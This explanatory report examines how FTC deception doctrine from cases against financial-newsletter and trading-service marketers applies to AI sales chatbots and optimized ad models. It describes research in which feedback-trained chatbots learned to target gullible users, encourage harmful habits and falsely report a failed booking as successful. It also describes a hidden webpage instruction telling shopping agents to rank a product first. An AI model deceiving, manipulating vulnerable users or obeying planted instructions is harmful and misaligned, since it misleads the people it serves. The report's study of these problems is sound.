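# What enforcement against deceptive direct-response marketing implies for AI persuasion rules

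## How direct-response marketing works, who polices it, and where AI enters

Direct-response marketing is advertising that asks for an immediate purchase or sign-up, so that the seller can measure each message by the orders it brings. Examples include mail-order catalogues, infomercials and many of the sponsored posts on Facebook. A soft-drink billboard doesn't qualify, because the seller can't tell which purchases it led to. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has for decades sued direct-response sellers over false earnings claims, invented deadlines and hidden terms. Securities regulators and state attorneys general have also brought cases. These cases have produced a set of legal concepts about what a seller may do to persuade someone to buy or sign up. Companies now use AI systems for the same kind of persuasion, and it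 is not obvious how much of that law still fits.

Financial newsletters are subscription publications that recommend investments or trading methods. Publishers usually sell them through long sales letters or videos. Buyers cannot inspect the product before paying, so their decision depends almost entirely on the pitch.

### The newsletter business

Direct-response marketing depends on a cheap first sale followed by more expensive ones. For example, MarketWise, a publicly traded publisher in Baltimore, gives away 22 products and sells 112 others at prices from about $100 a year to $5,000, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026). About 374,000 of its roughly 2 million subscribers pay, and most of the rest never will. Its average customer is at or near retirement age.

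The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against MarketWise and other companies that the city groups together as Agora, describes a business with two parts. Insiders call the first subscription the "front end" and the later clubs and premium services, which cost thousands or sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, the "back end". A former marketing employee told the city that the group loses money on winning customers, at $150 to $500 each, and makes its profit on what they buy later. These are allegations, not findings, but the arithmetic is plausible. If a publisher loses $300 on each new customer, its profit from repeat buyers has to cover the losses on everyone else. The first sales letter therefore also serves to identify readers who respond to such letters, and the publisher sends them its later offers.

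None of this is illegal in itself, and many respectable businesses lose money on new customers. MarketWise reports that over half of its 2025 billings came from people who had subscribed for more than four years, and takes this as a sign of deep relationships. A critic could also read the figure as a sign that the back end, meaning further sales to existing customers, is working as intended.

Sales letters have conventional parts, and the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019) against several Agora companies, which settled in 2021, describes a typical example. The product was a set of pamphlets on reversing diabetes. One of the companies also sold a financial newsletter, promoted with talk of secret government money. The diabetes pitch, an hour-long video, centers on a "shocking, hidden cause" of type 2 diabetes. It gives the remedies names like "Himalayan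 Silk", which viewers would have trouble looking up. It then offers as proof a university study, a doctor with 37 years in practice and a claimed success rate of 100%.

Testimonials can persuade where the seller's own proof cannot, because a satisfied customer appears to have no reason to exaggerate. The watchdog group Truth in Advertising records in its case file, *Agora (Monument & Cathedral Holdings)*, that the newsletter publisher Stansberry & Associates removed testimonials in 2014 after the group objected to them as deceptive. A deadline discourages the reader from taking time to think. In the diabetes pitch, emails warned that places at an online talk were very limited, and viewers who tried to close the video saw a pop-up message that they would "forfeit the chance" to learn more. The last technique is a guarantee of either the result or a refund. The doctor in the video personally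 guaranteed the result. Sellers more often guarantee a refund, which makes the purchase feel free of risk, though the buyer is protected only if the refund arrives.

Each part of a direct-response ad can be honest. The study may be sound, and the offer may really close on Friday. How the seller chooses between drafts partly determines whether customers get the honest version.

### The A/B test

Direct marketers choose their messages by experiment. In an A/B test, the seller sends two versions of a message to randomly chosen groups and keeps the one that gets the better response.

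In a hypothetical test, a publisher sends letter A to 50,000 people and letter B to another 50,000. Letter A brings in 500 orders (1.0%) and letter B brings in 600 (1.2%). If the letters were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least that large in only about one test in 400, so the publisher keeps B. If the publisher then sends B to a million people, it should bring in about 2,000 more orders than A would, worth $200,000 at $100 each.

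Now suppose that the letters differ in a single line, and that the line in B says the offer closes on Friday. That deadline may be real or made up. The test picks the winner only by the number of orders, so a false deadline does as well as a true one as long as readers can't tell the difference.

False copy has a standing advantage in these tests, although a true line that sells better will still win. A writer who is free to invent has more lines to try than one who must keep to the facts, and the best line from a larger pool tends to win. The winner then becomes the baseline for the next test, so gains compound. Five wins in a row of 20%, the gain in the example, would multiply the original response by about two and a half (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5). Real gains usually shrink sooner than that, but the letter can still become steadily more misleading without anyone intending it.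 A seller can reduce the effect by subtracting refunds from orders, so that lines that disappoint buyers score worse, but this works only when buyers discover the problem in time to ask for a refund.

This kind of measurement is routine. MarketWise analyzes customer response "down to the individual advertisement", uses AI to study its customer data, and plans to invest more in AI marketing tools.

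### Three forms of optimized AI system

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) noted that marketers already use A/B tests to find the best slogans, and suggested that click rates could be used to tune a language model in much the same way. In this report, an AI system is "optimized" if someone has instructed, selected or trained it to raise a measured response such as sales, sign-ups or time spent. Companies can use these three methods separately or together.

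The simplest way to use AI in direct-response marketing is to tell a model to sell. A company that deploys a chatbot can give it standing instructions that customers never see, which may include a list of products to promote. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this with ordinary commercial models that had no special training in sales. Frequent e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue, in which a random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, barely above the 20% expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% did. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose those books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Most of the effect therefore came from the instruction, and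 little from the chat format.

In the second arrangement, a model writes versions of an ad and the public's response determines which ones are shown. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool of this sort that Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers. An advertiser enters ad text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser can keep up to five versions, with or without edits. Meta's delivery system then shows the public the ones that perform best. This is an A/B test in which the drafts take much less work to produce. The results are not used to train the model.

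Training moves the selection inside the model. Jiang and colleagues collected past ads that differed only in their text, noted which version of each had drawn more clicks, and used those pairs to build a scoring program that predicts how well a new text will do. They then adjusted the language model, over many rounds of writing and scoring, to maximize the average value of

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y).

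Here r is the predicted appeal of the ad text y that the model writes in response to the request x. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its earlier version, and the last term penalizes wordiness. The weights β and α set how much the two penalties count. No term measures accuracy. The drift penalty helps keep the model truthful if it started out that way, but it also preserves any bad habits the model had.

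The resulting model raised click rates by 6.7% in a ten-week trial. It is less clear whether such training makes models less honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found more deceptive marketing alongside higher sales in simulated markets. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026), a company's study of its own sales agent, reports higher revenue with few unsupported claims, but the company had also trained the agent to avoid them.

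One complication applies to all three. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a good deal of sales copy. A model may therefore produce a deadline or an overconfident promise because such phrases are common in pitches, even if nobody instructed it to or rewarded it for doing so.

### The agencies

The FTC has the widest remit, though banks and most genuine non-profits are among the exceptions. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns a point that matters to their choice. Unfairness means substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Neither definition depends on the technology that delivers the message, so the ban covers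 chatbots as well as diabetes pamphlets and stock newsletters.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces federal securities law, so it has no authority over claims made to sell a false cure for diabetes. It can sue anyone, including a publisher, for fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also supervises investment advisers. Newsletter publishers generally avoid that supervision through the publisher's exclusion, which exempts general and impersonal commentary. MarketWise relies on the exclusion and warns its shareholders that registering as an adviser would bring duties to clients, record-keeping rules and SEC inspections.

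Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, enforces the state's own consumer protection laws. Some of these laws go beyond Section 5. Maryland's covers abusive practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. In May 2026 the state invoked all three against a company that had offered homeowners cash agreements that the state considers illegal loans, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Charges Against MV Realty* (2026). Cities occasionally bring cases too. Baltimore is suing Agora under a city ordinance, and the local news outlet The Banner reports that the case may depend on proof that the newsletters reached and harmed Baltimore families. Agora disputes the city's authority to seek such large penalties.

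These powers overlap a good deal. When Truth in Advertising challenged Stansberry's testimonials in 2014, it planned to complain to the SEC, the FTC and the Maryland attorney general about the same marketing if the company did not act.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is influence over what people believe or do that works through their own thinking and that they could in principle resist. It includes both good and bad arguments. Deception will keep its Section 5 meaning. Manipulation is persuasion that undermines people's judgement by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, whether or not they believe anything false as a result.

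AI researchers usually draw the categories a little differently. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, treat deception as a kind of manipulation that plants a false belief. They observe that manipulation can also work without a false belief, as when somebody plays on another person's emotions to get them to act. US consumer law has more trouble with this second kind. Section 5 has an established test for misleading messages but no separate category for manipulation, so a pitch that exploits someone using only true statements will usually have to count as unfair for the FTC to act against it.

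The boundary is also hard to find in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about their body. A chatbot that sells gym memberships could easily do both in one reply.

Everyone in a test group gets the same sales letter, which a person wrote and a regulator can attach to a complaint. A chatbot's pitch may be generated for one customer and never repeated. The model can change its approach from one reply to the next, over a conversation that lasts for weeks, and it produces far too many messages for people to review. Legal concepts that depend on what a reasonable customer would take a message to mean have a fair chance of carrying over to chatbots, since customers read a chatbot's sentences much as they read anyone else's. It is harder to be confident about concepts that depend on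 what the seller knew, whether advice was general or personal, or whether the speaker was proposing a sale at all.

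## What makes a claim deceptive

The FTC has judged deceptive claims by the same three-part test since October 1983, when it condensed decades of decisions into a letter to Congress. Under that letter, the *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) will find deception when:

1. a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers,
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
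3. the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

A claim only has to be likely to mislead, so the agency doesn't have to find a customer who fell for it. The agency also doesn't have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, the lawyer Sayyed (2026) criticizes much of the agency's recent thinking on AI but accepts that motive is irrelevant to liability. This simplifies cases about AI, because nobody has to decide whether a language model can intend something.

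Intent can still serve as evidence. If a seller intended an ad to convey a certain meaning, the FTC presumes that reasonable people would read it that way and that the meaning matters to them.

### Express claims, implied claims and omissions

An express claim is one the seller states outright, and an implied claim is one that readers infer from the words, pictures and setting. An omission is deceptive when the seller leaves out a fact that people need to avoid being misled by the rest. The 2019 complaint against the Agora companies alleges all three.

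The diabetes pitch relied on express claims. Its presenter, a doctor, promised that type 2 diabetes would be gone in 28 days without dieting, exercise or drugs. He blamed the disease on radiation from phones, computers and televisions. The FTC alleged that diabetes is treatable but not curable, that such radiation doesn't cause it, and that "Himalayan Silk" was mulberry extract, which is sold in shops. The pamphlets, which cost $249, contradicted the claim about dieting by telling readers to fast for at least 12 hours overnight and eat fewer carbohydrates.

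Agora Financial, one of the companies, promoted its newsletter by advertising "Congressional Checks". It told readers that a 2017 tax law entitled them to monthly payments, such as $6,235, if they added their names to a list by a certain date. Pictures of the checks carried the seal of Congress, which implied that the government was paying. According to the FTC, the company made these pictures from stock photos and doctored a congressman's financial disclosure form to show such a check.

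Readers who paid $4.95 for shipping received a "free" book and a subscription to the newsletter. The book recommended dividend-paying shares with an average yield of 4%, and it had no list to join. At that yield, earning $6,235 a month would require investing about $1.9 million ($6,235 × 12 ÷ 0.04), and even the $939 a month in one ad would require about $280,000. The FTC charged the failure to mention this cost as a separate deceptive omission.

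Sellers don't have to disclose everything a buyer might like to know. An omission becomes deceptive when the seller's other statements, or the setting, lead buyers to assume something that the omitted fact contradicts. For example, someone who sees a nearly new used car at close to list price may assume that nobody has used it in a way that damaged its value. A dealer who knows that someone has must tell the buyer.

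### Net impression

The FTC judges an ad by its net impression, the overall meaning a reasonable consumer takes from it, rather than by checking each sentence separately. A Listerine label put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line about colds and sore throats. The mouthwash may well have killed millions of germs, but the FTC found that the two lines together presented it as a remedy for colds.

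An accurate sentence in the text may not rescue a false headline, since many people read only the headline. In one case about a contest, however, the text did correct a misleading headline, because nobody could enter without reading the text. Even a correction before purchase can come too late if the seller used a deceptive first contact to win the customer's attention. A chatbot that makes a false claim and withdraws it ten messages later could violate this rule.

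People can disagree about what an ad implies. In the 1980s Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk, and linked the milk to the calcium that children need. Kraft did use five ounces per slice, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC read the ads as implying that a slice had all the calcium of five ounces of milk. Kraft had changed "has five ounces" to "is made from five ounces" and later added a small on-screen note giving the true proportion, but the FTC still found the ads deceptive.

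In *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (Flaum, 1992), a federal appeals court held that the FTC may rely on its own reading of an ad if the implied claim is reasonably clear from the face of the ad. The court rejected Kraft's argument that the agency needed outside evidence of what consumers understood, such as a survey. For claims that are harder to discern, the agency does need surveys, expert opinion or consumer testimony. Flaum, who wrote the opinion, conceded that there was a strong policy case for making such evidence the rule.

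The *Kraft* approach suits a television commercial that millions of people see in the same form, but the meaning of a chatbot's reply can depend on everything the customer typed beforehand. An official who reads the reply in isolation might miss an implied claim or imagine one. The FTC would probably need outside evidence more often, for instance by showing whole conversations to a sample of consumers and asking what they understood the chatbot to be claiming.

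Materiality may become easier to prove. The FTC presumes it for express claims, for implied claims the seller intended, and for claims about health, safety, cost or the central features of a product. For other claims, it looks for evidence. In a survey Kraft cited, only 1.7% of respondents said they would stop buying its cheese slices if they knew about the lost calcium. The FTC pointed instead to Kraft's conduct, including an executive's advice to leave the ads alone because they were lifting sales. Kraft replied that the ads as a whole, not the calcium claim, had lifted sales.

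An A/B test of a single line can defeat that reply, because it measures how much the line affects choice. Training results are less clear, because a newly trained model changes many phrases at once, so the company could make Kraft's argument again. Even so, a company that optimizes for orders tends to accumulate evidence that its wording matters to buyers.

### Puffery and substantiation

Puffery is vague or exaggerated praise that the law assumes nobody takes as a factual claim. The FTC generally does not act against puffery, claims about taste or smell, or honest opinions whose source and limits people understand. The puffery exemption has limits. One company argued that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but concluded that, among the company's other inflated claims, the phrase would help persuade buyers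 that the antenna was better than others.

An opinion also loses its protection if the speaker doesn't honestly hold it, misrepresents their qualifications or the basis for it, or phrases it so that listeners would reasonably take it as fact. The FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a factual claim.

AI companies use puffery too. "Like an expert in your pocket" is one of the slogans at issue in a policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the draft concerns companies that steer their systems toward undisclosed ideological objectives. Sayyed objects that the FTC treats such slogans as an implied promise about how the systems work, without evidence that consumers read them that way. He seems right about the slogans taken alone, but they don't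 determine how customers understand what the system later tells them about a particular product.

A factual claim can break the law even if it is true. Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold for a factual claim before making it. The FTC (1984) reasoned that anyone who makes an objective claim also implies that they have good grounds for it, and that buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew there were none. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have the tests. Where an ad promises no particular level of proof, the seller needs a "reasonable basis". How much evidence that takes depends on:

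- the type of claim and product
- the consequences if the claim is false and the benefits if it is true
- the cost of obtaining evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

Proof that turns up later doesn't cure the violation, though the agency will often decide not to sue over a claim that proves true.

This timing is awkward for generative AI. A publisher can check a sales letter before mailing it, but a chatbot composes each claim as it delivers it, so nobody can review the exact sentence in advance. The seller can instead hold evidence for a fixed set of facts and restrict the chatbot to them, perhaps with a second program that compares each reply with the product file before the customer sees it. Tannenbaum's sales agent made few unsupported claims, so the requirement doesn't look impossible to meet. But a company that lets a model make product claims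 it has no evidence for is taking a legal risk, even when those claims turn out to be true.

### A WealthPress claim, step by step

WealthPress sold trading recommendations, typically for $1,000 to $2,500 per service. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) describes a five-minute YouTube ad for one service, Blitz Alerts. The presenter offered to show viewers how they could "potentially" make $24,840 or more every week (about $1.3 million a year) with simple trades that required no knowledge of the market.

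The word "potentially" makes the sentence almost impossible to disprove on its own, but the rest of the promotion gives it a firmer meaning. In the longer sales video, the presenter told viewers they could collect "an easy $7,000 the very next day", and supposed subscribers described returns of 962.5% and 1,250%. The FTC therefore alleged a broader representation, express or implied, that buyers were likely to make substantial profits.

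One test is whether the claim is likely to mislead. According to the FTC, WealthPress didn't know whether its subscribers typically made money, and its own limited surveys showed that a number of them had lost money. The presenter also described spectacular trades in shares such as Nordstrom, but the trades predated the service, so no subscriber could have received them as recommendations. In many cases the company had searched old price data for large jumps and then pretended to have predicted them.

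WealthPress would presumably have pointed to its disclaimers in its defense. They stated that testimonials were exceptional and that nobody was promising profits like those in the ads. To find the main disclaimer, a customer had to scroll to the bottom of the home page, click a small link and read a very long page in small grey print. The FTC argued that few people would see it and that it wouldn't correct the impression even if they did. The disclaimers may have hurt the company, because by writing that the results were not typical, WealthPress came close to admitting that it had no basis for advertising them as likely. A refund guarantee wouldn't have been a defense either.

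**Would reasonable consumers believe it?** The $24,840 figure is unusually exact for puffery, and the presenter backed it with named shares and dates. These details make it more believable, although one could argue that no sensible person expects $1.3 million a year from a stranger on YouTube. WealthPress also aimed its ads at people looking for trading advice and told them that beginners would do fine. Beginners have little basis for judging which returns are realistic.

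**Is it material?** Profit is the whole purpose of a trading service, so this part is easy.

The FTC looks closely before suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because sellers of such products depend on repeat customers. A trading service that costs over $1,000 has none of these features. WealthPress and Agora both settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

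### Four AI outputs

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that a $300 tent has a sewn-in groundsheet when it doesn't. The claim is express, false and about a central feature of the product, so it meets all three parts of the test even though nobody at the shop wrote it.

The July draft complicates this slightly because a footnote, which Sayyed notes with approval, separates deliberate steering from hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce because of technical limitations. The distinction makes sense for a general-purpose assistant whose maker promises only to aim for accuracy, but it is a poor fit for a shop, whose customers rely on its descriptions of its own goods. An advertiser who makes an honest mistake in a brochure gets no such exemption. A standing notice that the chatbot can make mistakes probably wouldn't help much, since customers still wouldn't know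 which statement to doubt.

The shop might also argue that such errors are rare, but rarity seems more relevant to whether the FTC should bring a case than to whether the claim was deceptive. The FTC's rule that a practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" was meant for cases where people read the same message differently. If the chatbot invents a feature in one conversation out of 200, most customers never see the false claim, but nearly everyone who does will believe it. At 200,000 conversations a month, that would be about 1,000 people.

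"This suits you perfectly" is puffery when a shop assistant says it to everyone. It carries more weight from a chatbot that has just asked a runner about weekly mileage, old injuries and foot width. The runner could reasonably take it to mean that the chatbot compared those answers with the available shoes and found this pair to be the best match. If there was no such comparison, the chatbot has misrepresented the basis of its opinion. The FTC could rely on that misrepresentation alone, without deciding whether software can honestly hold an opinion. Personalized conversations therefore leave less room for puffery than catalogues do.

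A comparison can mislead even when every statement in it is true. For example, a customer might ask a chatbot to choose between two laptops, and it might reply that model A has a brighter screen and three more hours of battery life without mentioning that model B is lighter and $200 cheaper. *Kraft* confirms that literally true statements can have misleading implications, and the FTC's *Statement of Policy Regarding Comparative Advertising* applies the same standard to comparisons as to other ads. However, advertisers don't normally have to list their rivals' merits, and buyers don't expect them to.

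The result probably depends on whose chatbot it is. On the website of the company that makes model A, most people would expect a sales pitch. From a retailer that stocks both laptops, or from a general-purpose assistant, they might well expect a balanced answer, and leaving out the price difference would then be misleading. The FTC would need evidence of those expectations. It once dismissed a complaint against a seller of unmarked crafts in Alaska because its lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaska natives had made them by hand. Sayyed raises a similar objection to the July draft, which cites a figure that over 90% of the time, users accept AI answers without checking them. As he points out, this may be evidence that people rely on the answers, but it doesn't show what they believe about the system's training objectives.

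The test fits least well when no person reads the pitch. Suppose a seller falsely states that a blender has a five-year warranty, and a software agent buys it for its owner without passing the claim on. The owner has no belief about the warranty, and the FTC wrote its 1983 test in terms of misleading consumers. One answer is to treat the agent as the owner's way of reading the page. Similarly, a seller who lies to an employee buying supplies for their boss seems to have deceived the boss. The lie about the blender also changed what the owner bought, which is the main concern of the materiality requirement. A court could plausibly accept this reasoning for plain factual falsehoods.

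The analogy fails when a page influences software in ways that wouldn't work on a person. A seller could hide an instruction in the page, invisible to human visitors, telling shopping agents to rank its blender first. The instruction makes no claim about the blender that could be false. People discount puffery such as "the world's best blender", but a badly designed agent might count it as evidence. It isn't clear what a "reasonable reader" would be when the reader is software, and a separate rule for sellers who address software would probably work better than stretching this one.

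### Messages aimed at a particular group

When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. Its examples include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The rule can also help a seller, since the FTC judges a drug ad for doctors by what doctors know. Agora opened its diabetes emails by asking whether the reader suffered from the disease, so the right standard is a reasonable person with diabetes.

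The FTC doesn't hold sellers liable for every foolish misreading of their claims, such as the belief of "a few misguided souls" that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

An AI system can learn to target a group without anyone choosing one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy-style chatbot. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The researchers gave these users background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and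 encourage their habits, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. It still did this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

The experiment involved no real people, concerned therapy rather than sales, and used a model that is now old. Harmful behavior also increased in larger models the researchers trained, and they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that found similar effects with human raters. It remains uncertain how far a sales system would go with actual shoppers, but the same incentive applies to sales. If a tactic works on 2% of customers and annoys the rest, a system that maximizes orders does best by using it only on the 2%.

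The targeted-audience rule would keep the 2% from being dismissed like the misguided few in the Danish pastry example, if it applies to a group that the model found for itself. It probably does, because the FTC's wording covers a practice that "affects or is directed primarily to a particular group", whether or not the company planned to target that group.

Gameable users are harder to define as a group than children or doctors, because what they have in common is mainly that the tactic works on them. If the FTC asked how a reasonable gullible person would respond, it would come close to abandoning the reasonableness requirement, but asking about the average customer would fail to protect the people the model had singled out. A possible compromise is to define the group by the cues the model responded to, such as a recent bereavement or repeated requests for reassurance, and to ask how an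 ordinary person in that situation would take the message. This would be a modest extension, since the FTC described its list of groups as examples only.

The message must still be misleading, and not all of this behavior was. Encouraging a bad habit may involve no false claim. In another of the experiments, users asked the chatbot to make a booking, the booking tool failed, and the users couldn't see the failure. After training, the chatbot often told them falsely that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. A regulator would have trouble finding a false statement in that question.

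Ordinary testing could easily miss such targeting. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for telling users what they want to hear. An investigator posing as randomly chosen customers would need about 150 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one susceptible customer (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05). The investigator could test more efficiently by designing the customers deliberately and making some of them lonely, anxious or eager for someone to tell them what to do.

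## False scarcity and false urgency

False scarcity is an untrue statement that supply, places or stock are limited, and false urgency is an untrue statement that an offer or opportunity will soon end. Both are claims of fact, so the FTC's ordinary deception test applies to them. But a lot of sales pressure involves no untrue statement, and the law treats it very differently even when it feels the same to the buyer.

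### Four kinds of pressure

Suppose a publisher sells an investing course. Its sales page could hurry buyers in four ways:

- A true limit: the teacher marks every student's work and can manage only 30 students.
- A false limit: the page says there are 30 places, but the course is a set of recorded videos and the publisher sells it to anyone who pays.
- A manufactured limit: the course is the same set of videos, and the publisher really does stop selling after 30 orders, purely to make people hurry.
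- Pressure with no stated limit: the page says "Don't wait another day to take control of your future" and mentions no places or dates.

Section 5 doesn't prohibit sellers from stating a real limit, and it shouldn't, because a buyer who isn't told that only two places remain may miss the chance to get one.

The false limit is deceptive even if the course turns out to be good. "Only 30 places" is an express claim, and the FTC presumes that express claims matter to buyers. This one may lead someone who planned to spend a week comparing courses to pay tonight instead.

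A manufactured limit is harder to attack because the statement is true. The publisher said it would stop at 30, and it did. But if the page gives a false reason for the cap, the FTC can challenge that reason as a separate claim. The publisher may also keep its word only technically, by closing the course on Friday and reopening it on Monday at the same price. Most readers would take "closes Friday" to mean that they would lose something by waiting, so the net impression would be false. No rule fixes how long the course has to stay closed, though a weekend is surely too short and a year is surely long enough.

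Honoring a manufactured limit can lose a seller more orders than it gains. Suppose 1,000 people are hesitating over the course. A deadline persuades 50 who would never have bought otherwise, but 80 who would have bought a month later miss it. Enforcing the deadline loses the publisher 30 orders overall, whereas quietly letting latecomers in would gain it 50. An honest deadline can be profitable with other numbers, but a rule that only requires limits to be real still removes more pressure than it might seem to, because many sellers wouldn't set a limit they had to honor.

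When an ad pressures people to act but states no limit, the FTC usually has no factual claim to disprove. "Don't wait another day", for example, is only advice. But context can imply a limit that the words don't state. If a clock counts down beside the word "Hurry", readers will assume that something ends at zero. The pop-up in Agora's diabetes pitch, which warned departing viewers that they would "forfeit the chance" to learn more, is a borderline case. If viewers could reopen the page a minute later, the limit it implied was false.

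### Rules and guidance

The FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (1964) cover false limits in half a sentence of section 233.5, under which retailers should not "make a 'limited' offer which, in fact, is not limited". Under the same sentence, they should not hold an "advance sale" unless they expect in good faith to raise the price later. This wording covers false limits and also some that look real, such as an introductory price that the seller has no plan to end. The guides are only advice about how the FTC reads Section 5, and the agency must still prove deception in each case.

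FTC staff returned to the subject in *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* (2022). Dark patterns are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The report's examples include false low-stock messages, false claims of high demand, countdown clocks that reset or disappear when they run out, and "limited time" offers with no deadline or a meaningless one. Most of these are false limits in a new format. The report isn't legally binding, but it makes clear that the staff regard a clock or a stock counter as a claim, even without accompanying text.

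European law is more explicit about the harm. The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances. The seventh is falsely stating that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time "in order to elicit an immediate decision" and deprive consumers of the time they need for an informed choice. A regulator who proves a blacklisted practice doesn't have to show that it would have changed the average consumer's decision, so the seller can't argue, as American sellers still can, that the false claim was immaterial.

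The entry covers only false claims, so it leaves out real limits that the seller has created, although these also take away time to think. It also covers only limited time, so a false stock count fits better under the directive's general ban on misleading statements, which covers a product's availability. The entry also refers to the seller's purpose, which is slightly awkward when a model writes the pitch. A court would probably look to the company, since a company that instructs a system to close sales quickly has the purpose the entry describes.

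### Described in three complaints, charged in one

According to the 2019 complaint against Agora Financial, the company told readers to claim their "Congressional Checks" by October 18. It said that those who missed the date would lose the next payment and that their money would go to somebody else. Near the end of a promotional video, the company said it wanted to keep the information to a small group because Congress might close the "loophole" if too many people used it. At the same time, it was promoting the checks through banner ads, mass emails and other companies' websites.

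The FTC did not mention a deadline or a shortage in any of its four counts against Agora. For the checks, a separate charge about the deadline would have added little. The FTC alleged that people couldn't collect money just by adding their names to a list of payees, so a deadline for adding them could hardly be genuine.

The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2022) concerns Raging Bull, which sold stock and options trading services online. Its free webinars often ended with a "purported limited-time offer". Kyle Dennis, one of its instructors, used what the FTC calls "high pressure tactics", including countdown timers, limited-time guarantees and warnings not to miss out. The FTC again described these tactics without charging them as violations. Its three counts cover earnings claims, claims that the services suited beginners with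 little time or money, and the difficulty of canceling.

According to the complaint against WealthPress, the presenter in the sales video for Blitz Alerts said that "the doors close" after 199 subscriptions because the service would lose its power if too many people had it. WealthPress sold more than 1,800 in the first year. For another service, PrimeTime, it told viewers that places at the special rate were limited and that the price would be at least $14,997 once those places were gone. The company never charged that much. Most subscriptions sold for $1,497, and all but a handful for $2,497 or less. WealthPress also presented recorded sales videos as free events about to start within minutes, which put viewers under time pressure before they had heard about any product.

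In its third count, the FTC challenged, among other things, the claim that people who didn't buy promptly would be unable to buy at all or would pay a substantially higher price. The FTC alleged that this claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and therefore violated Section 5 in its own right.

WealthPress's explanation for the Blitz Alerts cap made the limit sound like a property of the trading method, which gave buyers a reason to believe it. If the company had stopped at 199 subscribers, the cap would have been real, but the FTC could still have asked whether WealthPress had any evidence that a 200th subscriber would weaken the service.

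WealthPress is a useful template for future complaints but a weak precedent. Urgency was one of five misrepresentations in one of five counts, and the case settled. Raging Bull settled too, so no court ruled on urgency in any of the three cases. The most likely reason for the FTC's restraint is that false earnings claims are the larger lie and account for most of the loss, and each additional charge needs its own proof.

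A case in which the deadline was the only falsehood would be harder to bring. A buyer who hurried into a sound product at a fair price has lost mainly the chance to compare, and that loss is hard to value, even with the figures from WealthPress. Nearly 6% of purchasers in the first launch of Blitz later disputed the charge through their card company, which is a high rate, but the complaint gives no way to separate those who regretted rushing from those who had believed the profit claims.

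### The older orders

The FTC's own decisions provide firmer authority. In October 2021, the FTC sent a Notice of Penalty Offenses to more than 1,100 businesses that promote money-making opportunities. The Notice lists practices the agency had already found unlawful in litigated cases, which can allow the FTC to seek civil penalties for them. One of these practices is falsely telling consumers "that they must act immediately to participate". The FTC lists twelve decisions from 1941 to 1980 as the basis for the Notice.

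One of the twelve resembles modern personalized selling. The FTC's *In the Matter of Universal Credit Acceptance Corporation, et al* (1973) involved companies that sold franchises for a credit card service and advertised the investment as $10,000. Franchise buyers earned money by signing up shops as members. In newspaper ads, the companies told readers to write "while your area is still available".

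According to the complaint in that case, the companies told people who inquired that they offered only a limited number of franchises. They also said that a "Regional Manager" was interviewing other applicants for the same area, so people had to act immediately. The FTC alleged that the companies set no limit on franchises and that no such manager existed. Everyone who inquired got the same form letter about rival applicants, which helped to show that the competition was invented.

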